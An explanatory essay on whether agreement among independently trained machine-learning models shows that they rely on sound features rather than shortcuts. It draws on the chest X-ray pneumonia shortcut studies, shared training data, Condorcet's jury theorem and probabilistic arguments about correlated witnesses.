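# Agreement among independently trained models as evidence that correct answers rest on sound features

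## Correct answers, sound features and independent training

People who use machine-learning models often ask several of them the same question and trust the answer more when the models agree. Engineers do something similar within a single product when they average the outputs of five or ten separately trained networks. An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task whose answers someone compares or combines. Agreement within an ensemble could be evidence that the shared answer is correct. It could also be evidence for the stronger claim that the models reached the answer through properties of the input that will keep pointing to correct answers in new cases. Models can agree on a correct answer without relying on such properties, and this tends to show up only when people start using the models somewhere new.

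### Ten networks and one X-ray

Suppose a research group trains ten neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospitals. The first hospital has many pneumonia patients and the second has few. Technicians at the first hospital also place a small metal token beside each patient, which leaves a white mark in the corner of the scan. When a new patient with pneumonia is scanned there, all ten networks correctly output "pneumonia". They may have relied on the cloudy patch that pneumonia causes in the lung, or on the white mark, which was correlated with pneumonia in the training scans only because the first hospital had more pneumonia patients.

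The example simplifies a real case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the scans from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from a network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen scan with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen scan without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH scans together had an AUC of 0.931 on new scans from the same two places and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. Ranking the new Mount Sinai and NIH scans only by how common pneumonia was at their hospital, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

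A network that the team trained only to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH scans. Its heat maps highlighted the metal token, but it did not need the token, since most regions of a typical NIH scan were enough on their own. The team then built training sets with the same number of scans and the same overall pneumonia rate, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. With an even split, the network scored 0.739 at the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With nearly all the cases at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of those scans showed pneumonia, but all four uneven splits that the team tried showed the same pattern.

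Retellings sometimes overstate these results. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, write that the model predicted reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". But the network trained on both hospitals still scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai scans alone and 0.733 on NIH scans alone, where recognizing the hospital could not help. It had probably learned some signs of disease as well. This is a little uncertain, because inpatient and emergency scans at Mount Sinai also looked different and had different pneumonia rates, so the network may have used that difference. A mixture of good and bad cues is probably typical.

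### Features, sound and otherwise

A neural network is a formula with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. The chest X-ray network in *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) has about seven million. Training repeatedly runs labelled scans through the network, compares each output with the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training includes no definition of pneumonia, and the weights can come to encode any property of the scans that helps reduce the error.

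A feature is a property of the input that a model detects and uses to reach its answer. A sound feature is linked to the correct answer wherever people mean to rely on the model. A shortcut is linked to the correct answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Let y be +1 for a scan with pneumonia and −1 for a scan without, and let f(x) be positive when scan x has the feature and negative when it does not. The feature is useful in a given setting if the average of y·f(x) over the scans there is above zero. The cloudy patch and the token are both useful in the training data. A sound feature is useful in every setting of intended use, while a shortcut is not useful in at least one.

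*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) gave a well-known definition of this type, in which the troublesome setting is an adversary making small changes to the input. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out that there is no agreed formal definition of a shortcut. Its own definition adds that a shortcut must be easy to learn.

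Whether a feature is sound depends on what the model is for. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by putting a drain in the chest, so a drain on an X-ray is a good sign that the patient has or had the condition. This link holds at any hospital that treats patients this way, so a test at a new hospital might not reveal that a model relies on drains. But the link fails in an emergency room, where the patient has no drain yet and a correct diagnosis is most needed. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network whose AUC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

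To find out which feature a model uses, one needs separating inputs, on which the sound feature and the shortcut give different answers. Examples are a scan with a cloudy lung and no token, and a scan with clear lungs and a token. Ordinary test sets contain few of them because developers usually draw the test scans at random from the same pool as the training scans. Geirhos and colleagues show the problem with a toy task, telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, sat at the top left or bottom right. Rules based on shape, position or the number of white pixels all pass a test on similar pictures. The simple network they trained had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance level when they moved the shapes.

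A convolutional network trained on the same pictures could not have taken that shortcut, because it applies the same small detectors at every position. Inductive bias is the tendency of an architecture and training method to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how reliably a feature indicates the label from how easily a network can extract it, and finds that networks rely too much on easily extracted features at the expense of more reliable ones.

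The training data and test score can also leave open which features a model will use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. A model that uses the sound feature can then score just as well as one that uses a shortcut, and inductive bias and luck decide between them. D'Amour and colleagues found that runs identical except for the seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the data, can settle on different shortcuts. In the X-ray example, by contrast, using the hospital as a cue raised the test score, so training pushed every run towards it, and ten runs would probably all end up using it.

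### Correct answers from the wrong part of the input

A test score shows whether an answer is correct but not how the model reached it, a point that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make in *MedQA-MM* about exam questions with medical images. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a small language model trained only on the text of question-and-answer pairs, with the images removed. On a held-out chest radiology benchmark, it outperformed human radiologists and every frontier model in the comparison without using the X-rays.

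Models that use the image may use less of it than their scores suggest. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) kept each question fixed and swapped the X-ray for another patient's with the opposite correct answer. Four of the eight systems responded to the image, but they kept about half of their originally correct answers after the swap made those answers wrong.

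In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to fill in only the lesion, whereas a swap changes the whole picture. Nine commercial models had been correct on 82.9% to 88.8% of the images with lesions. With the lesion erased, they still reported it on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images. Automatic erasure can leave traces, so specialists checked a sample of 36. On the 20 erasures they accepted, the models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time. No model reported a finding on a blank image, so something in the picture was driving these answers, but often it was something other than the lesion. If several of the models had agreed on an original image, their agreement would have looked the same whether they relied on the lesion or on something else.

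### What "independently trained" covers

Two models can differ in their seed, their sample of data, the source of that data, their architecture and who built them. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared 82 image classifiers with one standard network and ordered them by how far their training departed from it: first only the random start, then settings such as the learning rate, then architecture, training objective and dataset. The further a model was along that order, the less its errors overlapped with those of the standard network. Independence therefore comes in degrees, and anyone who claims that some models are independent needs to explain what they share.

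Independently trained models often share a great deal. For example, Rajpurkar and colleagues built an ensemble of ten networks to detect fourteen conditions, including pneumonia, in chest X-rays. All ten had the same architecture, learned from the same NIH scans, and started from weights trained on the same collection of ordinary photographs. They also shared labels revised by an earlier ensemble, which had added any diagnosis it predicted that the original labels lacked. The team selected the ten by their error on a single tuning set. The networks seem to have differed mainly because of randomness in training.

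Mixing architectures changes the inductive bias, but the models still learn from the same scans and labels. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested six widely used models that learn by matching images to text, and all six did worse on pneumothorax images without chest drains. Pedersen and colleagues cite a comparison across four public datasets, which found that no architecture consistently maintained its performance when the source of the scans changed and attributed most of the failures to the data.

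Models from different companies seem the most likely to be independent, but they share much of their training text. The companies write their own code, buy or collect some of their own data and make their own decisions about later training. Language models need enormous amounts of text, though, and much of it comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) describes the archive as arguably a foundational building block for these models. In a Mozilla Foundation count cited by Common Crawl, at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 had learned from filtered versions of the archive. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes large-scale processing of such web data, plus digitized sources such as books, as standard for nearly all language models since GPT-3 in 2020.

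Developers also train some models on the outputs of others, a practice called distillation. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports Musk's testimony that xAI had done this to some extent, and Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, quotes him as adding that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models. It is hard to tell from outside how much distillation makes the resulting models alike. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that training data is among the subjects companies disclose least about.

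*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) tested whether decision systems built from common components give the same people bad outcomes. It provides some direct evidence that shared components affect how similar the outcomes are. Sharing training data reliably made them more alike, but sharing an underlying model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it.

| Set of models | What differs | What usually stays the same |
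|---|---|---|
| Seed ensemble | Starting weights, order of the data | All the data, labels, architecture, training method, benchmark |
| Mixed-architecture ensemble | The above, plus the design of the network and with it some of the inductive bias | Data, labels, most of the training method, benchmark |
| Models from different companies | Code, design details, private data, later training | Much of the web text, the general training method, public benchmarks, sometimes each other's outputs |

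### Two claims and the witness analogy

When the ten pneumonia networks agree, their agreement might support either of these claims:

1. The answer is correct. This patient has pneumonia.
2. The networks are right for a reason that will carry over to new cases. They use a sound feature, and they will go on working at a hospital with different tokens, or none.

A doctor can check whether the networks' diagnosis is correct by examining the patient, but not whether the networks relied on sound features. Checking that requires testing them on inputs where sound and unsound features lead to different answers, or examining what the networks compute. Relying on sound features does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, since a network that uses only the state of the lung can still miss a faint case.

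The idea that agreement supports both claims comes from how people judge witnesses. For example, three strangers who have never spoken to each other see a car drive away from an accident, and each gives the police the same number plate. A mistaken witness could have named any of a huge number of plates, so three separate mistakes would almost never match. The obvious explanation is that all three saw the plate, and this is convincing even if none of them is especially reliable.

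The ten networks never exchanged anything either. Each started from its own random weights and trained separately. Networks that are wrong about a single yes-or-no scan must all give the same wrong answer, but across several hundred scans there are an astronomical number of possible error patterns. If the networks agree on every scan, coincidence is a very poor explanation. A good explanation is that their answers reflect the truth about the patients.

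The same argument applies to features. A large collection of X-rays contains many accidental regularities: tokens, the grain of a particular scanner, lettering in the margin, the framing that a portable machine produces. If each network relied on a different one, these regularities would eventually fail to occur together on some scan, and the networks would disagree. If they keep agreeing, the natural guess is that they have all found the disease, the one thing that positive scans everywhere share. This guess is more plausible when the models have different architectures, data and developers, because it is harder to think of anything else they could have in common. The argument depends on conditional independence, which means that once the truth is known, one source's report provides no further information about another's.

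## What probability theory says about agreeing witnesses

If sources are conditionally independent, the weight of their agreement is easy to calculate. Suppose each of n sources answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, whichever answer is right, and all of them say yes. If the right answer is yes, every source is correct, which has probability pⁿ. If the right answer is no, every source is wrong, which has probability (1−p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if a rival is true. Here it is:

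(p / (1−p))ⁿ

One source that is right 80% of the time gives a ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1. Five such sources give 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1.

Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds that the answer is correct. If half of a hospital's patients have pneumonia, the odds start at 1 to 1, and five agreeing networks raise the probability of pneumonia to 99.9%. If one patient in a hundred has it, the odds start at 1 to 99 and end at about 10 to 1, a probability of 91%.

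When the sources disagree, each no vote cancels one yes vote. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) gives the general formula. With v yes votes out of n, the exponent changes from n to 2v−n, the margin of victory, so a vote of 52 to 47 is exactly as strong evidence as a vote of 5 to 0. This sounds wrong, probably because such a close vote would make most people doubt that the sources were right 80% of the time.

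Agreement counts for more when there are many ways to be wrong, which is why three strangers who name the same number plate are so convincing. Suppose there are ten possible answers, and a mistaken source is equally likely to give any of the nine wrong ones. A source with only 20% accuracy gives any particular wrong answer with probability 0.8/9, or about 0.089, so its ratio is 0.2/0.089, or about 2.25. If ten such sources agreed, their combined ratio would be more than 3,000 to 1, even though each is usually wrong.

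The calculation requires independence in a fairly strict sense. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, Bovens and Hartmann imagine a murder inquiry in which one source reports that the killer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The story fits together well, but this is little evidence that it is true if the sources planned it, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them guessed the rest from it. In the second case, all three reports depend on the same observation, even if the sources never spoke to each other.

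### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published a theorem about majority votes on questions with two possible answers. He assumed that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that voters are right or wrong independently of each other. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right grows with the number of voters (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

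The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands on the correct answer with probability p, which is more than half. Over many votes, the share of correct ones settles near p, so the majority is probably correct. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time in a group of three, 94.2% in a group of five and 98.8% in a group of eleven. Even if each voter is right only 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right less than half the time, the same reasoning shows that the majority in a large group is almost certain to be wrong.

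According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it is defensible that larger groups are more reliable, but not that huge groups become infallible. The problem is the assumption that votes are independent. Even if a secret ballot keeps voters from influencing one another, their votes will correlate if they saw the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same noisy room. People often overlook this and suppose that votes are independent as long as no voter influences another.

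One could try to restore independence by looking only at cases in which all these shared influences are the same. But some shared circumstances are misleading, such as when a convincing liar testifies at a trial, and each voter is then more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on juries calls this a fundamental tension, because the more one does to make independence plausible, the less plausible it becomes that voters are better than chance in every case.

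Ensembles have the same problem. Ten networks may each be right on 90% of scans but wrong on most scans where the patient is healthy and a metal token appears in the corner. On those scans, a larger ensemble is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. Models can also fail together simply because some inputs are harder than others.

### Whether agreement can create credibility

Condorcet assumed that each voter was more likely to be right than wrong. Philosophers have argued over whether agreement can give a reason to believe something when no single source does. C. I. Lewis wrote in 1946 that unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story can make it very probable, because they could have told so many different false stories. But he held that each witness needs some initial credibility, however small.

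Laurence BonJour disagreed in 1985. At the time he defended coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, quotes him as writing that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required" if the witnesses are truly independent. BonJour thought that enough agreement would leave truth-telling as the only available explanation.

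The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* reconstructs the dispute as a question about whether three conditions can hold together:

- Each report on its own leaves the probability of the claim unchanged.
- The reports are conditionally independent, both if the claim is true and if it is false.
- The reports together raise the probability of the claim.

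Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that agreement between two witnesses cannot raise the probability of a claim if their reports are conditionally independent and each report alone leaves that probability unchanged. Erik Olsson published a more general proof in 2002. A report that leaves the probability unchanged must be equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Because the reports are conditionally independent, their ratios multiply, and the product is 1 however many witnesses agree. In the yes-or-no case, this is the formula with p = 0.5.

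BonJour's view can still seem right because witnesses can sound worthless even when each one's report is evidence on its own. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, discusses a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them called Smith. Several witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, independently name Smith. If Smith is guilty, each witness names him with probability 0.5. If he is innocent, only a liar would name him, and a liar is equally likely to name any of the nine innocent suspects, so the probability is 0.5/9, about 0.056. Each report is therefore nine times as likely if Smith is guilty as if he is innocent. The first report raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 50%, and the second raises it to 90%.

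For a witness to have no credibility in this case, they must be nine times as likely to lie as to tell the truth. Several liars are still very unlikely to all choose Smith, but the witnesses are now equally unlikely to all be honest, so the two improbabilities cancel. Even twenty such witnesses would leave the probability of Smith's guilt at 10%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Roche has suggested elsewhere that BonJour only meant that a single report leaves the probability of its claim at 50%. On that reading BonJour is right about Smith, although this is an unusual definition of a lack of credibility.

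Bovens and Hartmann agree that if sources only guess, any coherence in their story is due to chance and gives no reason to believe the story. Their own impossibility result, which concerns a different question, shows that no measure of how well claims fit together can guarantee that a better-fitting set of claims is more probable, even if the sources are independent, somewhat credible and equally reliable. Schubert and Olsson (2012), in *On the Coherence of Higher-order Beliefs*, report that Olsson took the impossibility results to disprove the coherence theory altogether, while Bovens and Hartmann thought them less damaging.

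*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2013) keeps much of the set-up of Huemer's theorem but shows that the theorem does not apply when the testimonies also agree on incidental details. Suppose, for example, that if a car hit a cyclist, each of two passers-by had a 50% chance of seeing it, and reports the crash and the car's color only if they saw it. If no car hit a cyclist, each has a 50% chance of inventing a crash and choosing the car's color at random. There are ten equally common colors.

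One report of a red car has a probability of 5% whether or not there was a crash, so it is not evidence for or against one. Two reports of a red car have a probability of 2.5% if there was a crash (a 10% chance that the car was red, times a 25% chance that both people saw it) and 0.25% if there was not (5% × 5%). The two reports together are therefore 10 times as likely if there was a crash, although each alone is equally likely either way. This does not contradict the theorem, because the reports are independent only given both the color of the car and whether there was a crash. The colors would also match if one passer-by had copied the other.

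Huemer later changed his mind. In *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007), he argued that coherentists can reject the assumptions behind the theorem, and he explains why in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. The independence requirement was meant to exclude cases such as a second witness who simply repeats the first. A weaker condition also excludes these cases. Given that the first witness makes the claim, the second must be more likely to make it if it is true than if it is false. He also reinterprets "one report is worthless" to mean that the probability of the claim stays the same when one witness makes it and the other does not. With these changes, agreement can raise the probability of the claim.

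Huemer still finds coherentism implausible. His new conditions also partly support Lewis, because if a second report would raise a claim's probability and its absence would leave that probability unchanged, then someone who has heard only the first witness should already believe the claim a little more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the original conditions are much better established in probability theory. Poston instead replaces probabilities with a score for how much a hypothesis explains. In his model, a single report fits honesty and deceit equally well, but several agreeing reports favor honesty. It is unclear how to convert such a score into a degree of confidence.

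This dispute matters most for machine-learning models when nobody knows how accurate they are on the inputs at hand. Suppose ten networks share a cue, and at a new hospital the cue is equally likely to make every network 80% accurate or every network 20% accurate. A unanimous diagnosis of pneumonia is then equally probable for a healthy patient and a sick one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The agreement is good evidence that the networks have something in common, but not that what they share has anything to do with the disease.

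### When agreeing sources may share one report

Usually one does not know whether sources are independent. Suppose there is a probability c = 0.3 that all of them are repeating a single report, which is right with probability 0.8. Otherwise they are independent, and each is right with probability 0.8. If they all say yes, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.2ⁿ)

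The first term on each line of the fraction covers the case of a shared report, and the second covers independent sources.

| Sources that all agree | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 30% chance of a shared report | Probability of a shared report, given that they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 30% |
| 2 | 16 | 7.8 | 39% |
| 3 | 64 | 9.1 | 45% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 7.8 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 5.3 | 80% |
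| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 4.1 | 97% |

The ratio peaks at three sources and then falls towards 4, its value for a single source. Ten independent sources that are each right 80% of the time would all agree only about 11% of the time, because one or two of them would usually make a mistake. Sources that repeat one report always agree, so each additional agreeing source makes it more likely that they are all repeating one report.

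Dissent can strengthen the evidence in this example because the example assumes that sources share everything or nothing. If nine sources say yes and one says no, they cannot all be repeating the same report, so they must be independent, and the ratio is 4⁸, or 65,536 to 1. Even a vote of six to four would give 16 to 1, compared with 5.3 to 1 for a unanimous ten. In reality, nine sources could copy each other while the tenth dissents.

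In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) found the same effect in several other settings. In one, archaeologists test the clay of a Roman pot to find out whether it came from Britain or Italy, and each test is wrong 30% of the time. One pot in a hundred comes from a workshop that added the element being tested for to its clay, and these pots test positive for Britain 90% of the time wherever they were made. If the two origins start out equally likely, five positive tests in a row raise the probability of Britain to about 95%. Further positive tests lower it, to about 62% after twenty and eventually back toward 50%.

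Gunn and colleagues take the error rates in their police example from experiments with eyewitnesses. Witnesses pick out the suspect 52% of the time if he is guilty and about 13% of the time if he is innocent. In a biased line-up, such as one where only the suspect fits the description, they pick him 90% of the time whether or not he is guilty. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues also mention a rule in ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant if all the judges of the Sanhedrin voted to condemn him.

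In these examples confidence returns to its starting level, because a contaminated pot or a biased line-up provides no information about the truth. In the common-source example the ratio falls only to 4, because the shared report is still right 80% of the time. If the tests on a contaminated pot were less accurate but each still added information, confidence would fall for a while and then rise again as more results came in.

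The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *Too good to be true*, doubted a news report of the police result, in which the witnesses become no better than a random guess as their number grows. He suspected that the conclusion depended heavily on an assumption about independence. The result does require strong assumptions. A biased line-up must affect every witness equally and make their identifications useless as evidence of guilt, and the shared failure must produce more agreement than the truth does. If contaminated pots tested positive only half the time, a long run of positive tests would be evidence against contamination, and confidence would keep rising.

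The fall is also small when the sources are very accurate, since accurate sources would agree anyway. With an accuracy of 99% and the same 30% chance of a shared report, three agreeing sources give a ratio of about 325 and ten give about 310. The difference from full independence is more important, since three fully independent sources with the same accuracy would give a ratio of nearly a million.

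### Jurors who see the same evidence

Jurors usually form separate judgments, but they all base them on what they saw in the same courtroom. Dietrich and List argue that this alone makes Condorcet's theorem inapplicable. Suppose you know a defendant is guilty and learn the first ten jurors voted "not guilty". You would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote the same way. If the votes were independent given the truth, you could learn nothing about the eleventh from the first ten.

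In their model, the truth affects the votes only through the evidence. The ideal verdict is the one a perfect reasoner would give from the evidence alone. Each juror has a better than even chance of reaching it, independently of the others. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority reaches the ideal verdict approaches 1. But the ideal verdict is wrong when the evidence is misleading, for instance because the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches, but cannot exceed, the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

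Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, and each juror interprets it correctly 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for n unanimous "guilty" votes is then:

(0.9 × 4ⁿ + 0.1) / (0.1 × 4ⁿ + 0.9)

This ratio is 2.8 for one juror, 7.9 for three and 8.9 for five, and it can never exceed 9. If guilt and innocence were equally likely initially, a unanimous jury of ten million would still leave a 10% chance that the defendant is innocent. A court that convicts only when the probability of guilt is above 95% could never convict on the votes alone.

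Each of these jurors is right about the defendant 74% of the time. Someone who knew only that figure and assumed the jurors were independent would calculate a ratio of about 187 for five unanimous jurors, but the true ratio is 8.9.

The ratio never falls here, unlike in the common-source example. Jurors are as likely to agree when the evidence is misleading as when it is not, so unanimity is no sign that something has gone wrong. In a very large jury, it hardly matters whether everyone votes "guilty" or only about 80% do, because either result leaves little doubt about which verdict the evidence favors.

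Networks trained on one dataset with different seeds are in much the same position as these jurors. The scans and labels are the shared evidence, and random choices in training lead each network to make its own mistakes in using it. Adding more runs averages out these mistakes, but if the labels are wrong for some type of patient, or the scans lack examples of it, all the runs share the problem. They also share each new patient's scan, which may be blurred or may not show an early infection.

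The comparison slightly overrates the networks, because Dietrich and List assume that each juror will probably reach the best possible reading of the evidence, and nothing guarantees this for a training method. With enough runs, the majority answer becomes whichever answer the method produces most often from that dataset, and a different architecture might have used the same scans better. Reducing the risk from misleading data requires models trained on different data, not just more runs.

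The same problem can arise when language models answer questions from shared material. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* describes a 2026 experiment in which agents that read a common feed accepted rumors more than half the time, even under majority voting.

### The effective number of votes

A simple formula gives a rough idea of how much correlation costs. Suppose each of n votes has the same variance σ², and every pair of votes has the same correlation r. The variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n−1)r)/n. The average of m independent votes would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting these equal gives the effective number of votes, which is how many independent sources would carry as much information as the correlated ones:

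m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

This is the Kish formula, named after Leslie Kish, a statistician who studied surveys in which people from the same neighborhood give similar answers. With r = 0.2, ten votes count as about 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred count as about 4.8. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, which is 5 when r = 0.2 and 2 when r = 0.5.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied the same problem for sources that give numerical estimates with correlated errors. They found that the value of each additional source can shrink very quickly and the upper limits on precision can be surprisingly low.

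For an ensemble, r should measure the correlation between the models' errors, not just how often they give the same answer. Two models that are each right 99% of the time will almost always agree, even if their errors are independent.

The Kish formula describes the precision of an average, so it can be badly misleading about unanimous answers. In the common-source example, the correlation between any two sources' errors is exactly 0.3, and ten sources have an effective number of 2.7. Treating them as 2.7 independent sources would give a likelihood ratio of 4^2.7, or about 42, but the true ratio for unanimity is 5.3. Errors are concentrated in the cases where every source repeats the same wrong report, so all ten are wrong together 6% of the time, compared with about one time in ten million if they were independent. Judging a unanimous answer therefore also requires knowing the all-wrong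 rate, the share of inputs on which every model in the set is wrong.

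## Why agreement on answers says less about the reasons for them

The formulas above are used to test whether a shared answer is correct. Testing whether the models use a sound feature means comparing different alternatives. When ten networks diagnose pneumonia from a scan, the diagnosis is tested against the alternative that the patient is healthy, but the claim that the networks are detecting the cloudy patch in the lung has to be tested against the alternative that they are detecting something else, such as the metal token in the corner of the scan.

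### When the patch and the token give the same answer

Suppose that either all ten networks detect the patch or all ten detect the token, without error. A patient with pneumonia is scanned at the hospital that uses tokens. All ten networks output "pneumonia" whichever feature they detect. The unanimous answer has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

Adding an eleventh network multiplies this ratio by 1, and so does adding a scan with both a cloudy lung and a token, or with neither. The ratio would still be 1 if a thousand networks agreed on a million such scans. Their agreement may be good evidence about the patients, since the patch and the token both go with pneumonia in these scans, but it is not evidence about which feature the networks use.

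Mistakes don't affect how strongly agreement favors one hypothesis over the other if they are equally common under both. If each network misses 5% of cases whichever feature it uses, and the misses are independent, all ten detect a given case about 60% of the time under either hypothesis. Mistakes matter only if one feature is easier to detect, and they can then make agreement favor the token, the unsound feature. A token is bright white, while a cloudy patch can be faint. If networks detect the token 99% of the time and the patch 95% of the time, ten unanimous answers of "pneumonia" favor the token by about 1.5 to 1.

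Test scores can hide the difference too. Suppose a labelled test set has 1,000 scans, of which ten are separating inputs. Networks that use the lung perfectly get all 1,000 right, and networks that use the token get 990. In practice, a network that scores 99% looks like a good network that failed on a few hard cases, and ten networks with that score look like ten good ones. To detect the difference, someone would have to look at the ten misclassified scans and notice what they have in common.

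### Agreement on separating inputs

A scan with a token and clear lungs does separate the two hypotheses, because the networks will output "healthy" if they use the lungs and "pneumonia" if they use the token. But all ten agree in both cases, so a developer who records only how often they agree will get 100% either way, and the ratio is again 1.

Only someone who has the correct label or already suspects the token could use the answer itself to distinguish the hypotheses. That person would not need an ensemble, because testing a single network would show which feature it uses. Developers often have neither the label nor the suspicion. When a new hospital starts using the networks, its scans arrive without labels, and nobody has a full list of the regularities the networks might have learned in training.

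Disagreement is more informative. If six networks use the lung and four use the token, they split six to four on every scan where the two features give different answers, which shows that some of them are not using the sound feature or are using it badly. Agreement on such scans rules out this mixture. It is evidence that the models use the same feature, or features that give the same answers on those scans, but it doesn't show whether that feature is sound.

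### Whether unsound solutions scatter

Ruling out a mixture would be strong evidence of a sound feature if networks that go wrong usually learned different shortcuts. The witness analogy depends on this assumption to count convergence as a sign of a sound feature.

Philosophers make the same argument about scientific instruments. If two different physical processes produce the same report, the report is probably not an artifact, because they are very unlikely to produce the same artifact. *Seeing Things*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Hudson's book on scientific observation, describes this as the argument's usual form.

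Suppose the training data contain five shortcuts that are equally easy to learn. Either training leads every run to the sound feature, or each run picks one of the five shortcuts at random. In the second case, the second and third runs each match the first with probability 1/5, so all three share a shortcut with probability 1/25, whereas three sound runs always agree. If three runs agree on enough separating inputs to expose any difference between them, the likelihood ratio is therefore 25 to 1 in favor of soundness. With ten runs it is 5⁹, or about two million, to 1.

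Now suppose these data lead every unsound run to learn the same shortcut. Unsound runs then agree as reliably as sound ones, and the ratio is 1 for any number of runs. In general, if an unsound run learns shortcut i with probability pᵢ, then n unsound runs all learn the same shortcut with probability Σ pᵢⁿ, and the ratio is 1/Σ pᵢⁿ.

| How unsound runs come to a shortcut | Ratio if 3 runs agree | Ratio if 10 runs agree |
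|---|---|---|
| Five shortcuts, equally likely | 25 | about 2 million |
| One shortcut 80% of the time, four others 5% each | 1.95 | 9.3 |
| Always the same shortcut | 1 | 1 |
| A 20% chance that it is always the same one, otherwise five equally likely | 4.3 | 5.0 |

The last row is probably closest to a developer's real position, because nobody knows in advance whether training will always lead to the same shortcut. If there is a 20% chance that it will, the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.2, or 5, however many runs agree. To reach even 25 to 1, the developer would need to be at least 96% sure that it won't, and agreement among the runs cannot establish that.

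The discussion so far assumes that either every run is sound or none is. Each run might instead learn the sound feature or a shortcut independently of the others. Agreement then favors whichever feature runs learn most often. If 30% of runs learn the sound feature and 50% learn the token, three runs that agree are 4.6 times as likely to share the token as the sound feature, and ten are about 165 times as likely. Agreement can still favor the sound feature when most runs learn shortcuts. If 20% of runs learn the sound feature and 10% learn each of eight shortcuts, a single run is probably unsound, but ten runs that agree favor the sound feature by 128 to 1.

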